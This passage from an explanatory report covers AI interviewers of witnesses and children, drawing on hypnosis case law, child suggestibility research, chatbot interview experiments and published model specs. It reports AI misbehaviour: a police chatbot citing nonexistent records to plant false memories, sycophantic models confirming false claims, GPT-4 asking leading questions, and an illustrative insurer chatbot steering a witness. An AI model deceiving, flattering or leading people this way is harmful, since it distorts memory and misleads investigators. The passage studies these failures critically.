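The EU's AI Act, by contrast, regulates systems according to their intended use. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps police evaluate the reliability of evidence, but doesn't specifically mention drafting reports or interviewing witnesses. A tool that only writes up an interview may therefore avoid the strictest requirements, while one that also rates the witness's credibility probably would not. For high-risk systems, the Act requires human oversight and mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's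 output too much. But even an officer who avoids that bias will have trouble checking what ADA wrote about the weather if they don't remember it.

### What courts did about hypnosis

American courts faced a similar problem when police began using hypnosis to help witnesses remember crimes. Hypnosis can make people more suggestible and more confident in their memories, whether true or false. Cross-examination doesn't work well on a witness who believes a false memory. Three cases from the 1980s dealt with this problem in different ways, but no reported decision appears to have applied them to a witness questioned by AI.

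In *State v. Hurd* (1981), a woman who had been stabbed could not identify her attacker until a psychiatrist hypnotised her, after which she named her former husband. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that such testimony could be admissible if the prosecution followed strict procedures. It had not done so in this case, so the identification stayed out. Each of the court's six conditions has a rough equivalent for AI:

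| Condition in *Hurd* | Equivalent for an AI interviewer |
|---|---|
| A trained psychiatrist or psychologist conducts the session | Independent experts have tested the system on witnesses |
| The hypnotist is independent of both sides | Neither side controls the system's instructions |
| Police record what they told the hypnotist beforehand | The court receives the prompt and any case files given to the model |
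| The witness first describes what they remember | The witness records an account before the AI supplies any detail |
| The hypnotist records all contact with the witness | The system keeps the whole conversation and every draft |
| Nobody else is present | No officer helps the witness to answer |

New Jersey abandoned this approach in *State v. Moore* (2006) after concluding that the safeguards could not control the effects of hypnosis. The safeguards may suit AI better. Hypnosis can make a witness suggestible even if the hypnotist asks neutral questions, whereas a chatbot influences a witness mainly through what it writes, all of which a log can preserve. If the log shows open questions and no feedback, there is much less reason to suspect the answers.

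In *People v. Shirley* (1982), the California Supreme Court barred witnesses other than the defendant from testifying about events they had discussed under hypnosis, including things they had remembered beforehand. A similar rule for AI would prevent a robbery victim who had answered a police chatbot's questions from testifying about the robbery, even if the victim had already described the robber in an emergency call. It could also disqualify anyone who had talked through a crime with ChatGPT at home. The rule would give police a strong reason not to use untested AI interviewers, but most of the harm would fall on victims.

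California's legislature soon softened the rule. Witnesses may now testify about what they remembered and reported before hypnosis if someone preserved that account at the time and the session met other conditions. This seems like the best model for AI. If a witness's first account were recorded, a later conversation with a chatbot would cast doubt only on details the witness added or changed afterward.

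In *Rock v. Arkansas* (1987), the defendant, Vickie Rock, had shot her husband, and after hypnosis she remembered that her finger had not been on the trigger. An expert found that the gun could fire without anyone pulling the trigger. The trial judge limited her testimony to what she had remembered before hypnosis, but the US Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that a state could not automatically exclude everything a defendant remembered after hypnosis. Courts had to consider whether the particular testimony was reliable, and the expert's finding supported Rock's.

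By the same reasoning, a court probably couldn't bar a defendant from testifying just because they had discussed the events with a chatbot. The decision rests on a defendant's right to testify, so it doesn't give prosecution witnesses the same protection. Even so, case-by-case assessment is the only workable approach to private chatbot use, because people at home don't follow police procedure. Judges could look at the chat log, any earlier account and the physical evidence. This would be harder if the witness had deleted the chat or couldn't remember what the chatbot had said.

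When police choose the AI, they can plan for the risk of memory distortion from the start, so courts should expect more of them. A reasonable rule would admit new details from an AI interview only if police had recorded the witness's own account first and could produce the full log. Courts could also refuse to treat an AI-drafted report as a record of an officer's memory unless the officer had first written or dictated an account without seeing the draft. Dictating it would take a few minutes, which would offset part of any time the software saves.

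## Questioning children and students

Adults question children both to test what they know and to find out what happened. A teacher who asks when the Second World War ended already knows the answer, but one who asks what happened behind the bike shed doesn't, and may have no other way of finding out. *Conversational apprentices* (Lamb and Brown, 2006), a review of research on interviewing children, concludes that how much children can tell depends heavily on how adults question them. A chatbot built for schools could easily treat both kinds of question alike, since much of its work is checking answers.

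### Sam Stone's visit

For *The Effects of Stereotypes and Suggestions on Preschoolers' Reports* (1995), Leichtman and Ceci had a man called Sam Stone visit the day-care classes of 176 children aged three to six. He said hello, remarked that he liked the story the teacher was reading, walked around the room and left after two minutes without damaging anything.

In the month before Sam Stone's visit, some children heard twelve stories in which he was kind but clumsy and kept breaking things. After the visit, all the children had four weekly interviews. For some, these included leading questions about a ripped book and a dirty teddy bear, such as whether he had dirtied the bear deliberately or by accident. Ten weeks after the visit, a new interviewer told each child that she hadn't been there and asked for everything that had happened. She then asked about the book and the bear. If children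 blamed Sam Stone, she asked whether they had seen him do it, and she gently challenged those who said they had ("You didn't really see him do this, did you?").

The results for the three- and four-year-olds were:

| What the children had heard | Blamed him unprompted | Blamed him when asked | Said they saw it | Still said so when challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stories nor leading questions | 0% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
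| Stories about his clumsiness | 0% | 37% | 18% | 10% |
| Leading questions | 21% | 53% | 35% | 12% |
| Both | 46% | 72% | 44% | 21% |

The first column of figures gives percentages of children, and the others give percentages of answers, because each child answered questions about both the book and the bear. Five- and six-year-olds made fewer errors, but 30% of those who had heard the stories and been asked the leading questions blamed him unprompted.

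The unprompted claims are the most worrying, because an interviewer will hear them even after asking an open question. The last column is harder to interpret because the challenge was itself a leading question, so a child who backed down may have been going along with an adult again. Leichtman and Ceci also assigned whole classes to the four conditions, and there were only eight classes, so one unusually talkative class could have affected the figures.

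Some children added their own details, saying for example that Sam Stone had soaked the bear in hot water before smearing it with a crayon. The researchers showed videos of three children to 119 specialists in children's testimony. The specialists found the least accurate child the most credible and the only fully accurate child the least credible. The videos were hand-picked, but the result shows that a confident, detailed account can fool experts.

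By 1993, 83% of the studies comparing preschoolers with older children had found the preschoolers easier to mislead. But age is only a rough guide, because children of the same age differ a great deal, and the usual age difference disappears or reverses in some memory tests.

### How the NICHD protocol limits suggestion

The best-tested way of avoiding such errors is an interview protocol from the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD). The interviewer begins with ground rules, for example that it's fine to say "I don't know". After some friendly conversation, the child practises describing a neutral event in detail. This teaches the child that the adult wants a full account and doesn't already have the answer, the opposite of what most classroom questions teach. The interviewer asks about the suspected event only after this practice.

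The protocol also ranks questions by how much they supply. *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* sets out the types, which might look like this after a playground accident:

| Question | When to use it | What the interviewer has added |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell me everything that happened." | As much as possible | Nothing |
| "You said Ben was there. Tell me more about that." | Often | Nothing, if the child mentioned Ben |
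| "Where was Ben?" | When open questions don't produce the information | A topic, but no answer |
| "Did Ben push you?" | Rarely, for essential details | A push |
| "Ben pushed you, didn't he?" | Never | A push, and the expected answer |

Interviewers find this hard to keep up. *AI avatar tells you what happened* (Haginoya, Ibe and colleagues, 2023) reports that in field research, the protocol improved real interviews when interviewers also received extensive feedback, but their performance declined once the feedback stopped. *Transfer of Avatar Training Effects to Investigative Field Interviews of Children* (Kask, Pompedda and colleagues, 2022) examined interviews by police in Estonia, where specialist officers can take a course based on the protocol. Before further training, the officers asked about 150 questions per interview, and on average only one was a broad invitation such as "Tell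 me what happened".

A good interview doesn't protect a child from what other people say afterwards. *Immediate interviewing increases children's suggestibility in the short term* (2018) tested whether an early interview that followed guidelines such as the NICHD protocol would guard children against later misinformation. The interview made them more suggestible at first, though not in the long term. This resembles the retrieval-enhanced suggestibility found in adults.

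### ChatGPT as the interviewer

A language model doesn't get tired or forget its instructions under stress, so researchers expected it to follow such rules better than people do. *Applying LLM-Powered Virtual Humans to Child Interviews in Child-Centered Design* (2025) proposes animated interviewers driven by GPT-4 and credits them with "consistent, neutral questioning". Experiments with earlier and similar models give less reason to expect this.

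In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, 78 children aged six to eight watched a short video of a man and a child taking photographs. ChatGPT-3.5 questioned 40 of them through an assistant, who typed in each answer and read out the next question. Untrained university students questioned the other 38. Both the model and the students were instructed to always try to use open questions.

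| | ChatGPT | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 11 | 23 |
| Closed questions | 63% | 58% |
| Fully open questions | 0.2% | 3% |
| Different correct details per child | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| False details per child | about 2 | about 3 |

ChatGPT asked one fully open question across all 40 interviews. The paper nevertheless concludes that ChatGPT was competent at following best practice, partly because it counts questions with words like "what" and "when" as recommended. Under the NICHD protocol, such questions should concern something the child has already mentioned. The paper's example, "What did they photograph?", is leading if the child hasn't mentioned photographs, and the interviewers' instructions had mentioned that photographs might be involved. The study therefore doesn't show how often ChatGPT introduced details. ChatGPT's interviews produced fewer false details overall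 than the students' did, but the rate per question did not differ significantly.

*Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026) reports a follow-up experiment in which a language model again used fewer open prompts than human interviewers, who this time had training. Each of the model's questions drew more correct details, but also more errors about central parts of the event. When the model wrote only the questions for the friendly conversation beforehand, and all children were then asked the same standard questions about the event, they recalled it more accurately than after human-written small talk. This suggests it would be safer for AI to help a child relax and for a trained person to ask what happened.

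*Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing* (Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain the weakness. The researchers gave GPT-4 and 60 people with a background in psychology written extracts from interviews and asked for the next question. GPT-4 wrote an open invitation 68% of the time, compared with 5% for the human participants. But when GPT-4 conducted whole interviews with simulated children who might have been abused, only 33% of its questions were of a recommended type, compared with 71% for professionals who had practised with feedback. GPT-4 obtained an average of 1.6 out of nine relevant details, while the professionals obtained 5.4.

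GPT-4 often strayed from the subject of the interview. When one simulated child mentioned the cartoon cat Doraemon, the model asked how the child felt when watching it, what sort of cats the child liked, and what was best about Doraemon. It also tended to drop the subject when a child answered "I don't know". This may have kept the number of false details low (0.4 per interview), but an interviewer who drops the subject can also miss real abuse. These models are old, and newer ones may be much better at staying on the subject. Developers would have to show this in full conversations, because a model's ability to write one good question evidently doesn't predict whether it will stay on the subject.

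Like the ChatGPT experiments, *Robot-Mediated Interviews*, by Wood, Dautenhahn and colleagues, studied how children respond during an interview. It compared how 21 children aged seven to nine responded to a small humanoid robot, KASPAR, and to a person. The robbery-video experiment, which used a generative chatbot to plant false details, tested only adults.

The most important gap is therefore the lack of direct evidence on how much a child would later misremember after a generative chatbot asked leading questions or confirmed a wrong answer. Young children might be easier to mislead than the adults were, as they are with human interviewers. But they might also treat a cartoon character on a tablet as less of an authority than a teacher. A version of the Sam Stone experiment could test this by having a chatbot ask one group of children the leading questions and a person ask another, with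 a neutral adult interviewing all of them ten weeks later.

### Simulated children who train adults

For now, AI may be more useful for simulating a child for adults to question than for questioning real children. Adults who question real children rarely learn whether an answer was true, so they don't find out when a leading question has led to a false one. With a simulated child, the software has a record of what "happened" and can tell them.

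In the system that Haginoya and colleagues tested, the interviewer speaks to a video of a child aged four or six. Software classifies each question and picks a reply at random, with probabilities based on research with real children. A recommended question has a 20% or 25% chance of getting a true detail. If the interviewer asks "Did your dad hurt you?" and the child has not been abused, the reply may still be "yes", which creates a false detail. Afterwards the interviewer learns the truth about the case and sees comments on four of their questions.

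Practice of this kind changes how people ask questions. Haginoya and colleagues describe a pooled analysis of 394 trainees, which found that feedback led to more recommended questions, more correct details from the simulated children and more correct conclusions. *Experience and Long‐Term Training Effects in Simulated Child Sexual Abuse Interviews* reports no substantial decline among child-protection workers and students four months later.

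Kask and colleagues found the improvement in real investigations too. In 24 police interviews before feedback training, 48% of questions were of a recommended type, compared with 59% in 11 interviews afterwards. Suggestive questions fell from about six per interview to two. Children who had not previously confirmed abuse were no less likely to do so when officers asked fewer direct questions, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference. The officers also chose which transcripts to submit, and may have picked their better ones after the training.

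In that study, however, a person listened to each question and classified it. When Haginoya and colleagues used software to classify questions, it agreed with human coders only 72% of the time on whether a question was good. Some trainees may therefore have received praise for leading questions. Of the 42 professionals in their study, the 15 who got feedback based on the software's classifications still improved, but the 13 who instead watched videos of good and bad interviews improved more. The 14 who got neither did not improve.

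Better questions also don't guarantee better information. In *Transfer of Avatar Training Effects to Mock Investigative Interviews with Adult Witnesses* (Tohvelmann and Santtila, 2026), feedback raised the share of recommended questions from 49% to 67% but did not significantly change how many correct or incorrect details the witnesses gave.

### Wrong answers that students remember

A student who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia has learned a false fact, which isn't a false memory in the sense used so far. But the two can arise in similar ways. A multiple-choice question exposes students to several plausible wrong answers, much as a misleading question exposes a witness to a false detail.

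In a 2005 study by the psychologists Henry Roediger and Elizabeth Marsh, students took a multiple-choice test and later answered general knowledge questions in their own words, with a warning not to guess. The earlier test helped them give more correct answers, but it also led them to give some of its wrong options as answers, especially when each question had listed more of them. A student who wrongly picks "Sydney" and gets no feedback has thought about the answer, committed to it and been given no reason to doubt it.

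The remedy is to tell students the right answer. In a 2008 experiment by Andrew Butler and Roediger, feedback, whether immediate or delayed, increased correct answers on a later test and reduced the number of wrong options that students repeated. An AI tutor can give this feedback on every question, but it needs a reliable answer key, because confidently "correcting" a right answer teaches students an error.

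AI-written text can help people learn when its facts are right. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 193 adults read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 in either a ChatGPT summary or a blog post by university experts, then answer factual questions. A second experiment with about 1,900 adults added student protests from 1968 and used Wikipedia articles as the human-written texts. In both experiments, readers of the AI summaries scored 0.48 standard deviations higher, which would put a typical AI-summary reader above about two-thirds of those who read the human-written texts. Labelling the summaries as AI-written made no significant difference, and readers of summaries with a deliberate political slant also outscored Wikipedia readers.

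The first experiment favoured the AI, because the researchers gave ChatGPT the test questions and answers and told it to cover them. The second avoided this by using questions that all the texts answered, and the AI summaries had the same advantage. Karell and colleagues suggest that the AI summaries were easier to read, with shorter sentences than the Wikipedia articles. None of the participants were children, and they took the test straight after reading, so the experiments don't show what they remembered later.

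This result doesn't conflict with the experiments on faulty accident summaries, because Karell and colleagues made sure the text contained the facts they tested, whereas the accident experiment added a false one. Clear writing may well make both true and false claims easier to remember, which is a good reason to check what an AI tutor teaches.

### When a tutor becomes an interviewer

Suppose a ten-year-old doing a history exercise with a school chatbot types that Napoleon won at Waterloo. The chatbot should say that he lost. Then the child types that Ben locked them in the toilets at lunch. The chatbot has no correct answer to check this against, and almost everything that made it a good tutor could now do harm.

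| | Quiz on a lesson | Account of what happened |
|---|---|---|
| An unlikely answer | Correct it and explain | Leave it as the child gave it |
| "I don't know" | Offer a hint or some options | Accept it |
| Asking the same question again | Useful practice | May suggest that the first answer was wrong |
| "Well done, that's right" | Helps the child learn | Confirms something the chatbot can't know |

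Repeating a question is an easy mistake to overlook. In class, a teacher who asks the same question twice usually means that the first answer was wrong, so a child who is asked again may change a true account. Hints are just as risky. "Was it Ben on his own, or did his friends help?" would be a reasonable prompt in a quiz about a story the class had read, but here it introduces friends whom the child never mentioned.

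A record can confirm some details of an event. If a class went to a museum and the teacher has the programme, a chatbot can tell a child that the visit was on Tuesday, but it can't use the programme to correct what the child says another pupil did there. If a child reporting bullying gets the day wrong, the chatbot should leave the mistake in the account, because whoever investigates may need to know what the child said before anyone helped.

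This situation is likely to arise, because children often confide in adults they see every day. *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* cites a study of 57 abused children aged three to seven, in which over 10% first told a kindergarten teacher and 2.6% police investigators or psychologists. A child who uses a homework chatbot daily might tell it first. The chatbot needs to learn only enough to involve the right adult, and it can usually do that by saying "Tell me what happened." If it then asks a dozen follow-up questions, the trained interviewer who later meets the child will not hear a first account.

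## How an AI should behave when it asks about past events

Psychologists and police forces have spent about forty years working out how to question people without leading them. An AI that asks about past events can take most of its rules from their work.

### The standards human interviewers use

The cognitive interview has the strongest evidence behind it. The psychologists Edward Geiselman and Ronald Fisher developed it in the 1980s for cooperative witnesses. The interviewer asks witnesses to picture the scene again and report everything, as in the Self-Administered Interview, and also to recount the event in a different order and from someone else's viewpoint. In a 1985 experiment, people watched a film of a violent crime and spoke to experienced law-enforcement interviewers two days later. Cognitive interviews drew about 41 correct details on average, compared with 29 for ordinary police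 interviews, and errors did not rise significantly. A 2010 meta-analysis of 25 years of studies, by Amina Memon and colleagues, found a large increase in correct details and a small increase in wrong ones.

An AI should probably not ask a witness to describe an event from another person's viewpoint. Asking what a shopkeeper could have seen, for example, invites a guess, and many human interviewers leave this step out.

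Police in England and Wales adopted the PEACE model in the early 1990s, after oppressive questioning had produced confessions that led to wrongful convictions. The letters stand for planning and preparation, engage and explain, account, closure, and evaluation. In the account stage, officers ask for the person's whole story, then clarify it, and only then challenge it with other evidence. The training's effect is less clear. In 2011 Colin Clarke and colleagues compared real interviews with suspects and found few differences between trained and untrained officers, perhaps because the untrained officers had picked up the approach from coworkers.

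The *Principles on Effective Interviewing for Investigations and Information Gathering* (2021) apply to a wider range of interviews. They are usually called the Méndez Principles, after Juan Méndez, a former UN Special Rapporteur on Torture who co-chaired the expert committee behind them. The Association for the Prevention of Torture says they aim to replace coercive interrogation with interviews based on rapport. The United Nations police (UNPOL) refer to them in their interviewing manual.

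APT's *The Méndez Principles at a glance* lists all six principles. Effective interviewing is based on science, law and ethics, and it gathers accurate information while applying legal safeguards. Interviewers must address the needs of people in vulnerable situations, and they need specific training. The last two principles call for accountable institutions and robust national measures. When a chatbot asks the questions, only the police force or company that runs it can be held accountable for the result.

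Much of the evidence for information-gathering interviews concerns confessions. A 2014 meta-analysis by Christian Meissner and colleagues found that, in experiments, these interviews produced fewer false confessions than accusatory ones without reducing the number of true ones. This is a good reason not to bully suspects, but even a polite chatbot can plant a false detail in someone's memory, so an AI interviewer needs more specific rules.

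### Nine rules

1. Take the person's own account before showing them any summary, report or recording. People who read a misleading summary often chose the wrong road sign.
2. Begin with an open question, and go back to open questions whenever possible. A list of fixed follow-up questions drew more wrong details than a single open question.
3. Introduce no detail that the person hasn't given. In the slide experiments of 1978, one passing mention of the wrong sign led many people to choose it.
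4. Don't say whether an answer is right or fits other evidence. Confirmation strengthened people's false memories of answers they had made up.
5. Accept "I don't know" without pressing. People made up those answers because the interviewer pressed them.
6. Reflect back only the person's own words. Changing "hit" to "smashed" led more students to report broken glass.
7. Never invite anyone to imagine what might have happened. An imagination exercise combined with personal details raised the rate of implanted memories.
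8. Keep the full exchange, including the AI's instructions and every draft. A record of the interview can expose invented details such as ADA's weather.
9. Say at the start that it is an AI, what information it has about the event, and that it can't check the answers. One person took GPT's silence as a sign that their account was right.

No published experiment appears to have tested the nine practices together. Hundreds of experiments support the rule against adding details, but there is much less evidence for the opening disclosure, since a robot's general warning about its own reliability did not protect people's memories.

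Some of the rules also conflict. If an AI has read that the car was silver and tells the witness everything it has read, it supplies the colour. It could say only that it has read another driver's statement and won't discuss it, but it may still reveal a detail in a question. The safest solution is to give the AI no information about the event until the person has finished their account, so that it can truthfully say it has none.

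The cognitive interview, in which witnesses picture the scene again, is compatible with the rule against imagining as long as they are recalling something they experienced. An interviewer can say "Think back to where you were standing when you heard the bang", but not "Picture what the driver might have been doing", which invites the witness to make something up. A witness who has no memory of the moment can only invent the scene, even in response to the first question. An AI should therefore drop the exercise as soon as the person says that nothing comes back, and should not use it at all for an unconfirmed childhood event.

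### A collision in a car park

Suppose an insurer's chatbot contacts a shopper who was loading bags into a car when two other vehicles collided nearby. The shopper heard a bang and turned round. In the first version of the conversation, the chatbot breaks nearly every rule.

| The shopper has just written | The chatbot replies | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| (Nothing yet) | "We understand that a silver car reversed into a van this afternoon. Can you confirm what you saw?" | The shopper learns the insurer's version before giving any account. |
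| "I heard a bang and looked round. The silver car was right up against the van." | "So you saw it smash into the van. How fast was it going?" | The shopper looked round *after* the bang. The chatbot has turned them into a witness to the impact and chosen a violent verb. |
| "Not sure. Quite fast, maybe?" | "That matches what the van driver told us. Was the other driver on the phone?" | A guess now has apparent support from evidence, and a phone has appeared from nowhere. |
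| "I don't know. I didn't really see her." | "Take a moment and picture her behind the wheel. Could there have been something in her hand?" | The chatbot rejects "I don't know" and asks for an imagined scene. |
| "There could have been a phone, I suppose." | "That's very helpful. I've written: 'I saw the silver car reverse quickly into the van while the driver was using her phone.'" | Praise follows the answer the chatbot was after. The shopper never claimed to have seen any of this. |

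In the second version, the insurer has given the chatbot only the time and place.

| The shopper has just written | The chatbot replies | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| (Nothing yet) | "I'm an AI system that takes first accounts for an insurer. I know you were in the car park this afternoon, but I haven't seen any reports or footage, so I can't tell whether an answer is right. 'I don't know' is a fine answer. Please tell me everything you remember." | The chatbot doesn't even mention a collision. |
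| "I heard a bang and looked round. The silver car was right up against the van." | "You said you heard a bang and looked round. Tell me more about what you saw then." | It uses the shopper's words and keeps the order of events. |
| "The car was half out of a space. The van driver got out and started shouting." | "What, if anything, did you see of the car before the bang?" | This is a specific question, but about a car the shopper has mentioned. "If anything" makes it easy to say no. |
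| "Nothing. I was loading my shopping." | "Thank you. You said the van driver started shouting. Tell me about that." | The chatbot leaves the gap alone. |
| "He said she'd reversed without looking." | "Thank you. Here is everything you've written. Is there anything you'd like to add or change?" | The chatbot shows the shopper's own messages, not a polished summary. |

The second account records that the claim about reversing came from the van driver, though it may disappoint an insurer that wants to know who was at fault. In a few weeks the shopper might forget where the claim came from and remember seeing the car move, but anyone with the original exchange could still trace it to the driver. In the first version, the chatbot's opening message has already mixed the claim into the shopper's own account.

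### Cases where the rules are hard to follow

Investigators sometimes have to put evidence to a witness. In PEACE interviews, they leave challenges until the person has given and clarified their account, and an AI should do the same. Once the witness has finished, the system should lock the account against editing. A human investigator can then decide what to disclose. The AI can present one item at a time, name its source and ask an open question, such as "A camera recorded a blue car leaving at 4.10. What can you tell me about that?"

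Even so, if the witness now remembers a blue car, their agreement no longer counts as independent support for the camera, because they may have got the colour from the question. The log should show whether each answer came before or after the disclosure.

Conversations are harder to handle when the person is distressed. Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I keep getting this awful feeling that my uncle did something to me when I was little." Replying "What he did to you was unforgivable" would confirm something the person has only wondered about. A lecture on false memories might stop them from raising it again. The chatbot could instead write, "That sounds very painful to live with. You don't have to work out tonight what happened." It could then ask whether they are safe and whether they would like help finding someone to talk to. Asking about safety is a closed question, but knowing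 the answer matters more here than keeping every question open.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the company's published guidance on how its models should behave, contains a similar example about friendship. A user feels like giving up on their friends, who "never understand me anyway". The rejected reply agrees that people can let you down. The approved reply sympathises and suggests talking to the friends, but doesn't accept the user's judgement of people the model has no information about. A chatbot can treat an uncertain memory in the same way.

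A user may also ask a general assistant to fill a gap in memory, such as what probably happened after the speeches at their brother's wedding. The assistant can help without suggesting an answer, for example by proposing that they look at photographs, check messages from that night or think about who they travelled home with. If the user still wants to know what usually happens after the speeches, the assistant should say that there is often dancing, and that it has no information about this wedding. If the user mentions that there was a fight and the police want a statement, the assistant should be far stricter. It should advise them to write down what they remember first, and decline to guess about the rest.

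When a person's account conflicts with a record, an AI taking a statement should leave the mismatch for investigators, as with the child who gets the day wrong. A household assistant has more reason to speak up. Suppose a man tells it that he hasn't taken his heart tablet, but the dispenser's log shows that it opened at eight that morning. If the assistant doesn't mention the log, he could take a double dose. The assistant should tell him at once that the dispenser opened at eight, that the log can't show whether he swallowed the tablet, and that he should ask a pharmacist before taking another.

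### Is a neutral assistant too cold to be useful?

People often tell a story because they want the listener to react. Someone who describes a humiliating meeting and keeps hearing "Tell me more about that" may reasonably conclude that the chatbot doesn't believe them. Coldness can also make an interview worse. Interviewers using PEACE or the later versions of the cognitive interview work to build rapport, because a relaxed witness who feels listened to is likely to say more.

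The rules restrict what an AI claims about the event, but it can still be warm towards the person. ChatCharlie thanked its witnesses and told them their accounts were helpful. That does little harm if every witness gets the same thanks at the same point, whatever they said. Praise becomes a problem when it depends on the answer, as it did with the phone in the car park. An AI can also explain its neutrality at the start: "I won't say whether anything is right, because I wasn't there. That doesn't mean I doubt you."

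This reply only partly answers the objection. A person who really was humiliated may want someone to agree that it happened and that it was wrong. Most friends would do so, but an AI that follows the rules can say only, "If your manager said that in front of everyone, it was unfair."

The rules can reasonably vary with the purpose of the conversation. A system that questions people for the police, an insurer or a school should follow all nine, because others will rely on the account. For a general assistant in ordinary conversation, three may be enough. It should not invent details about the user's past, confirm what it can't know, or encourage the user to imagine events to remember them. Users can still complain about a manager or laugh about a terrible holiday under these rules. The assistant should switch to the full set when the user mentions possible abuse or a formal statement, claim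 or complaint.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, appears to have published a rule on how its models should ask people what they remember. Both have rules on honesty, flattery and manipulation that cover part of the problem.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency in the new version mean being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that followed this could not tell a witness that an answer matched records it had never seen. The new version also makes objectivity the default. Users can ask the model to take a particular side, but it should not choose one because it thinks that is what they want to hear.

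The new Spec also has a section on memories, the information a model keeps about its users. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) reports that the model must distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and must not make unfounded claims about what it has stored, deleted or forgotten. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) adds that the model should answer fully and correctly when users ask how it used such information. These rules would forbid a chatbot from inventing an earlier conversation, such as one about getting lost in a shop.

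Under another part of the same section, as 日本時事新聞 also reports, the model should carry over preferences and corrections from earlier conversations so that users don't have to repeat themselves. This is convenient for booking a restaurant but could cause trouble in an interview, where a witness should describe the event afresh, without an AI reminding them of what they said last time.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, rules out even white lies, and also false impressions created through selective framing. Claude may put things kindly and choose what to emphasise, but it must not mislead. This is close to what the distressed person in the earlier example needs. The constitution also rules out flattering people or influencing them in ways that bypass their reasoning.

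The companies seem to differ on how far a business can change these rules. In OpenAI's 2025 version, the rule against lying was a default that developers could override, although OpenAI's usage policies prohibited some kinds of deception. The ban on steering users applied to the model's own agenda, so it might not have covered an insurer's. Anthropic's constitution lists protections that businesses can't remove, including a ban on manipulating users against their interests. The police chatbot in the robbery-video experiment, which cited nonexistent records as instructed, would probably have broken Anthropic's rule, but it is less clear whether it would have broken OpenAI's.

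Neither company's honesty rules would prevent leading questions, the most common problem, because such questions can be entirely honest. GPT's question to a participant about a lookout, for example, contained no lies or flattery. A developer who wants neutral questions therefore has to ask for them specifically.

Publishing rules for a model also doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. Under OpenAI's February 2025 guidelines, according to The Decoder, a model should act as a sounding board "rather than a sponge that doles out praise". That April, the company had to withdraw a ChatGPT update because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models still don't fully follow the Spec. Anthropic also reported sycophantic behaviour by Claude in 25% of conversations about relationships, in a 2026 study quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. In such conversations,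 people often describe what someone else did, and the model gets only their account.

Worked examples might help models more than another general principle. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. OpenAI could add an example in which a user half remembers a car turning without signalling and asks for help making the insurance claim sound more certain.

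## How to test an AI that questions people

Instructions alone don't stop an AI from asking leading questions. In Järvilehto and colleagues' interviews with simulated children, GPT-4 was instructed never to ask leading questions, but it still asked one child, "Do you ever get touched by the teacher when you are playing soccer?" Unless the child had already mentioned touching, that question introduced the allegation. Developers therefore have to test how the AI behaves in conversation and how that affects people's memories.

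### What existing tests measure

Several research teams have tested how models respond to false claims when nobody has told them to mislead. In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) chatted with models about roughly 1,000 popular films and then asked about "the scene with the Hitler reference". Claude Opus 4 confirmed the scene for 8% of films, GPT-5 for 46% and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 50%. Only about 12% of the films contain such a reference, so GPT-5 must have confirmed a nonexistent scene for at least a third of them. When the user insisted, GPT-5 confirmed the scene for 68% of films.

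The same models did better or worse depending on the test. Dutta and colleagues also had each model invent false scenes, then had a user describe those scenes as favourites. GPT-5 accepted only 13% of them, while Gemini accepted 59% and DeepSeek 65%.

*AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which researchers put 100 false statements to seven models, 50 times each. The share of responses that affirmed a false statement ranged from 0.08% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 12.3% (ChatGPT 3.5). ChatGPT 3.5 accepted 3 of the 100 statements at first and 18 by the fiftieth repetition. Obscure statements made up 18% of the prompts but 23.4% of the affirmations, which is a bad sign for interviews, since what one person saw is a very obscure topic.

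*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested a more natural situation, in which a student or professor asks for reading material and mentions a false claim in passing. Seven models, including GPT-5.5, pushed back in 65.3% of their replies and mixed pushback with praise or agreement in 29.4%. The researchers then showed some of the replies to 300 people. Among English speakers, only 28.7% of ratings called the false claim inaccurate after an indirect correction, and only 46.7% even after an explicit one.

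All of these models are now out of date, and current ones may behave quite differently. A bigger problem with using these results to judge an interviewer is that the user supplies the false detail in these tests, and the model has usually learned enough to recognise it. In a witness interview, the danger is that the model will introduce a false detail itself, because it has no way to check what happened. A model that rejects every false claim about films could still ask a witness what colour the getaway car was when the witness hasn't mentioned a car.

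These tests reward a model for correcting the user, but an interviewer who hasn't seen the event should neither correct the witness nor agree. A model trained to do well on these tests might become a worse interviewer. The tests do measure how readily a model confirms what a user says, which matters most when someone half remembers an event and asks a general assistant about it.

### Software that classifies questions

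Researchers can already sort an interviewer's questions automatically. *Automated Question Type Coding of Forensic Interviews and Trial Testimony* (Szojka, Yashraj and Lyon, 2025) describes a language model trained on questions that interviewers and lawyers in Los Angeles had asked children in sexual abuse cases. The model distinguishes open invitations, questions with words such as "where" or "how", questions that offer options (including yes or no), and remarks that aren't questions. Its labels matched those of human coders for 95% of about 52,000 utterances that weren't in its training data. When other coders reviewed the mismatches, they judged the model correct more often than the original coders. The model takes less than a minute per interview, while a person takes between half an hour and several hours.

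It doesn't look for suggestive questions, though. "How did he touch you?" counts as a "how" question whether or not the child has mentioned touching. Järvilehto and colleagues also left suggestive questions out of their automatic coding, because judging them often requires context beyond the question itself. Department of Justice Canada's *Child forensic interviewing* notes that any type of question can be leading. A human or automated coder must therefore compare each question with everything the witness has said so far.

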